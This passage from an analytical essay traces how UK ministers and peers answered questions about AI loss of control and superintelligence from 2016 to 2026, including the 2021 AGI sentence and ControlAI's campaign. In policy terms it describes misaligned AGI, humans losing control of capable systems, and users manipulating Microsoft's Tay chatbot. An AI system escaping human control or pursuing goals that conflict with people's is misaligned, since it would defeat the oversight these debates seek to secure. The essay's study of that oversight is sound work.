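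In their seven answers, ministers never addressed the possibility that people might lose control of a very capable system. None of the seven members had mentioned it, so it would be unfair to call the answers evasive for leaving it out.

Ministers would probably have referred a question about superintelligence to the bodies they named in these answers. Perry's answer, in the text on Parallel Parliament, names the AI Council and the planned centre for data ethics, and mentions a £10 million fund to encourage regulators to work with start-ups. Ashton named the same two bodies four months later. Henley told his questioner, according to Parallel Parliament, that the £9 million centre was the first of its kind in the world and would help to "negotiate the potential risks and opportunities for the benefit of consumers". But the centre's job did not cover superintelligence.

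The most open question came in March 2018, when an MP asked about "the level of threat" and left James to choose which threat to discuss. In her reply, which Parallel Parliament carries, she mentioned the Office for AI and the ethics centre and then turned to cyber security, where the department had a policy and the National Cyber Security Centre had technical experts to advise it. When a question is vague, the officials drafting the reply usually answer the part they already have something to say about.

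Giddens had named dangers "from labour markets to weaponry" and doubted the government's claim that AI would raise productivity. Ashton accepted that there were "problems and dangers", but his most specific evidence was about productivity. He said the Dutch airline KLM had doubled the number of written customer inquiries it handled in a year while increasing its staff by 6%.

Three years later, at least two departments received the same question about the threats and opportunities of AI "in respect of their Department's responsibilities". Warman's reply for the digital department, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2021), opens exactly as Henley's had in 2018, by saying that the government was aware of a broad range of views on AI's potential. On risks and threats, Warman cited a review of bias in automated decisions. Solloway, in Parallel Parliament's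 *Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2021), wrote that the department treated AI as "novel and contentious" when it bought digital services, and so gave it extra scrutiny.

Both departments answered the question they were given, which covered only their own work. But a danger that no department is responsible for cannot appear in answers collected this way, and the national risk assessment had the same gap. A peer could have avoided the problem by asking the government as a whole.

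Warman's other answer that month is the clearest case of a minister turning to economic growth. The MP had asked about international safeguards on AI development, one of the few subjects in the table that would matter a great deal if a system far more capable than people were on the way. The answer, on Parallel Parliament, starts with the technology's potential to "unlock high-skilled jobs, and increase productivity". It then describes Britain's innovation-friendly approach to regulation, and only after that mentions talks at the Council of Europe, UNESCO and other international bodies.

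### Jo Swinson and the chatbot

The Liberal Democrat MP Jo Swinson used the phrase "loss of control" in a Westminster Hall debate on AI ethics on 17 January 2018. Westminster Hall is the Commons' second debating chamber, where a minister replies but MPs do not vote. Swinson began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to talk like a young person. Microsoft boasted that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users taught it to post abuse and praise genocide, and Microsoft closed the account within 24 hours.

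Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a small example of what Jim Dowd had asked the Commons committee's witnesses about in 2016, a system that learns something its makers never intended. Microsoft could switch Tay off, but Bostrom expects that to fail with a system much more capable than its owners. Swinson went on from Tay to an American court algorithm that wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, a beauty contest whose robot judges disliked darker skin, and jobs lost to automation. "Many of us will feel a lack of trust and a loss of control," she said, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She was describing how people feel when a machine makes a decision about them that they cannot challenge, and her remedies were transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness.

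Lee Rowley, a Conservative, added that some American judges trusted an algorithm's decision more than a person's because a machine had made it, which is how passive loss of control begins. James, who had been a minister for about a week, replied that important decisions on matters such as medical diagnosis, sentencing and defence "cannot be delegated solely to algorithms" and that human oversight remained essential. Ministers made few firmer statements about control before 2021, but James did not explain how anyone would ensure that people continued to exercise that oversight. She ended her speech by discussing PhD places, visas and business adoption of AI.

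### Autonomous weapons

Members also asked about autonomous weapons, in exchanges that are not graded here. Before Giddens spoke in April 2018, Ashton had told the Lords that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate future weapons systems. He argued that the law had been flexible enough to cope with submarines and aeroplanes, and that Britain was obliged to check whether each new weapon complied.

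Submarines and aeroplanes are a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than they seem. They changed where and how people fought, but a crew still decided whom to attack and could be held legally responsible. The objection to autonomous weapons is that there may be no person who makes that decision and can be held responsible for it. Henley gave Lord Browne a similarly general reply that November.

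Steven Croft raised the matter again on 25 May 2022, when peers debated the Liaison Committee's follow-up to the 2018 report (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence*, 2022). He went through the 2018 committee's five principles, which he thought worth revisiting although "not perfect, in hindsight". He called the fifth, on the power to hurt, destroy or deceive, "a major piece of unfinished business" and linked it to lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots of all kinds". His reading supports the view that the peers had weapons in mind when they wrote the principle.

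### The sentence in the National AI Strategy

By then the government had committed itself to more than any of these questions had asked. In its National AI Strategy, published on 22 September 2021, it said that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. It thereby accepted that misalignment, the danger at the centre of Bostrom's argument, was a proper concern of government. Ministers presented the strategy to both Houses in a written statement, so members had no minister to question, as they would have after a spoken one. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay made the statement in the Lords on 11 October. It calls AI "central to how we drive growth and enrich lives" and promises a plan for tracking the strategy's success (UK Parliament, 2021). None of the questions and speeches found from the rest of 2021 and 2022 quotes the strategy's sentence about AGI or asks ministers what taking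 the risk seriously involved.

MPs did ask about the strategy. One asked what definition of equality it would use (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, 2021), and another question was about sharing the gains from higher productivity with workers (Parallel Parliament). Both were submitted on 17 September, five days before the strategy was published, so the askers could not have seen the sentence. Chris Philp, the minister who had taken over from Warman, began both answers by saying that the strategy would keep Britain a global leader in AI. The MP who asked about a new hub for AI standards in February 2022 could have seen the sentence, but asked how officials had consulted industry, according to Parallel Parliament.

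The May 2022 debate offered a better opportunity to raise AGI. Croft was well placed to do so, since he had told the House in 2018 that AGI once kept him awake. But in his speech he said that even the best AI "as yet" came nowhere near the complexity of the human mind. Parkinson, replying for the government, promised a white paper on AI governance later that year and said ministers were considering common principles on issues "such as safety". Nobody mentions AGI in the extracts that Church in Parliament published.

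A member who had noticed the sentence could have asked which minister was responsible for the risk and what the department had done about it since September. The government had written the sentence itself, so no minister could credibly have dismissed the question as science fiction.

### 2023 and 2024

Questions to ministers became more direct soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 the crossbencher Lord Birt asked what the government made of the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. In Birt's wording, Hinton was concerned that companies were introducing AI before anyone could fully assess the risks. Viscount Camrose answered for the government (Parallel Parliament, 2023). No question found from 2016 to 2022 cites a scientist's warning in this way.

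The ministers' answers changed more slowly. Asked in June 2023 whether the science department was monitoring "artificial consciousness technology", Paul Scully, a Conservative minister, replied that people should distinguish existing AI from artificial consciousness and AGI. According to Parallel Parliament, he added that some had argued both were theoretically possible but that "many researchers disagree".

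This was a step back from the 2021 strategy, which Scully did not mention. It also fits poorly with the survey that Brundage and colleagues cited in 2018, in which few AI researchers doubted that machines would eventually overtake people. Scully may have been thinking of consciousness, where doubt is much more common. He did say that the government planned a central function to scan for emerging risks, rather like the body Huw Price had proposed in 2016.

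A Commons inquiry into the governance of AI held its hearings that year. Its first witnesses were two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, who had also given evidence to the 2016 committee. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair began by asking for a definition of AI, whereas Nicola Blackwood had begun in 2016 with Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon. In November the inquiry heard from Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park that month. His first worry was that people who wish Britain harm would get powerful tools. He also described, according to UK Parliament, "more catastrophic risks" that come from handing over ever more social and economic processes to AI. Someone working for the government was now describing passive loss of control, an idea that MPs and peers had heard in 2016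 and 2018 only from Oxford academics or the Earl of Erroll.

The Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, without a committee report having prompted the debate. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher, opened by saying that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had highlighted the speed of progress, and that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who thanked a young Cambridge researcher for help, thought the subject was now arguably the most important in the world. Rees asked how humans could "remain in the loop" as machines took charge of fast-changing networks such as traffic and electricity grids (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

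In his reply, as summarised in UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence*, Camrose promised "the right guardrails" and protection for the public "without holding businesses back". Henley had struck a similar balance in 2018.

Committees still gave the subject little space. On 21 November 2024 peers debated a report on large language models by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger had counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259, just under 3%, which was about the same share as general AI and the long term had in the Commons report of 2016. The Lords report expressed a hope that concerns about existential risk would decline as understanding grew. Strasburger said he was "not happy to rely on hope" and asked what ministers were doing about the risk, "albeit a small one", that people might lose control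 of AI and that it might wipe out humanity (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). By the standard used for the earlier cases, he *pressed*, while conceding that the danger was unlikely. Neither the MPs of 2016 nor the peers of 2018 had taken that position.

### The answers of late 2025

A year later, members were using the word "superintelligent" in written questions. Baroness Eaton, a Conservative peer, asked whether the government had assessed the impact of superintelligent AI on national security (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying on 7 November for what was now a Labour government, said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously".

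The sentence then became standard. Lloyd used it on 12 November in answer to a peer who had asked what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI, and added that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament). On 3 December the junior minister Kanishka Narayan used it in answer to an MP's question about monitoring and regulation, adding that the government would take "further steps, where required" (Parallel Parliament). Lloyd repeated it on 17 December when Lord Robathan, a Conservative, asked about the risks of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 21 January 2026 Narayan used it again, this time about AGI alone, and added that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid AI progress" (Parallel Parliament).

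The new sentence resembles the one in the 2021 strategy but commits ministers to something slightly different. In 2021 the government took seriously the long-term *risk* of AGI whose goals conflict with people's. In 2025 ministers took seriously the *possibility* that someone will develop AGI or superintelligence, which could be welcome. But they also dropped "long-term" and named superintelligence.

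The answers also refer to a body, as Perry's and Henley's had, in this case the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and study their dangers. Each of the longer answers lists "the potential for loss of control presented by autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects. This is a change from 2018, because ministers could now name an institute with staff who studied the danger.

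Still, Eaton had asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment. According to Parallel Parliament, Lloyd replied that the institute was building an evidence base but did not say whether an assessment existed. The peer who asked about powers was told that existing rules already applied, which did not quite answer the question either, since those rules were not written with superintelligence in mind.

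### January 2026 and after

The Lords discussed the subject at least five times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. Fairfax opened the first debate by citing the MI5 warning about loss of control and a statement by scientists and company chiefs that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he says that reducing this risk should be *the* global priority. According to Hansard, he feared that Britain had perhaps five years to protect itself, and he asked ministers to show conviction. The next speaker, the Conservative Lord Colgrain, began with AI's potential as a driving force across the country.

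On 22 January a peer from the minister's own side reminded the government of its promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence, "which experts warn could lead to the extinction of humans". In the same exchange, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government answered a question about defence procurement by describing the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British start-ups. Four days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about regulating superintelligence. Lloyd told him that the AI Security Institute's work on emerging risks would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and that its findings would inform the existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt called this a nuanced approach, then raised the warning from MI5.

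On 29 January he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, spoke next and agreed with him. "Control is the key issue," she said, describing a choice between immense benefit and "a catastrophe for humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). No minister or former minister had spoken about AI in such terms in the debates of 2016 to 2022, with the partial exception of Lord Reid, who was mainly concerned with responsibility.

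The older pattern continued when superintelligence came up again on 3 February. The Conservative Lord Ranger of Northwood said that most experts expected "the singularity" between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and then asked how small AI companies could win government contracts (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His dates are close to those in the surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt described to MPs in 2016 as a reason to start preparing. Ranger used them to change the subject, so his remark is a clear case of *set aside*.

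Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the danger of extinction from superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech of 8 January, and Hunt thanked it too when he opened the debate on a moratorium. Browne in 2018 and Wera Hobhouse in 2021 also had outside help with their speeches, but the organisations that helped them had several concerns, of which superintelligence was one at most. Because of ControlAI's involvement, the number of speeches in 2026 overstates how many members came to the subject independently. Its help does not make their support insincere, since a peer who warns of extinction in the chamber has to defend the warning afterwards.

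The campaign has continued in the Commons, where, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drew up the bill, which aims to prevent the development of such systems in Britain and elsewhere. The law firm notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, Narayan listed the government's measures for responsible AI, which Westminster Brief records as the AI Security Institute, an industry that checks AI systems for customers, and regulation "at the point of use". An MP then cited warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats". Regulation at the point of use has the same gap as the intelligibility rule that the Lords committee proposed in 2018, since it applies only once somebody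 puts a system to use.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, opened a hearing by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would "take off on its own". According to the committee's transcript, the chair then said that the committee wondered what this would mean for the human race, and introduced Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence. The Commons committee of 2016 had also quoted Hawking's warning, but without comment.

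Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign. The all-party group for future generations had nearly as many members in 2021, but joining it did not commit them to a view on AI.
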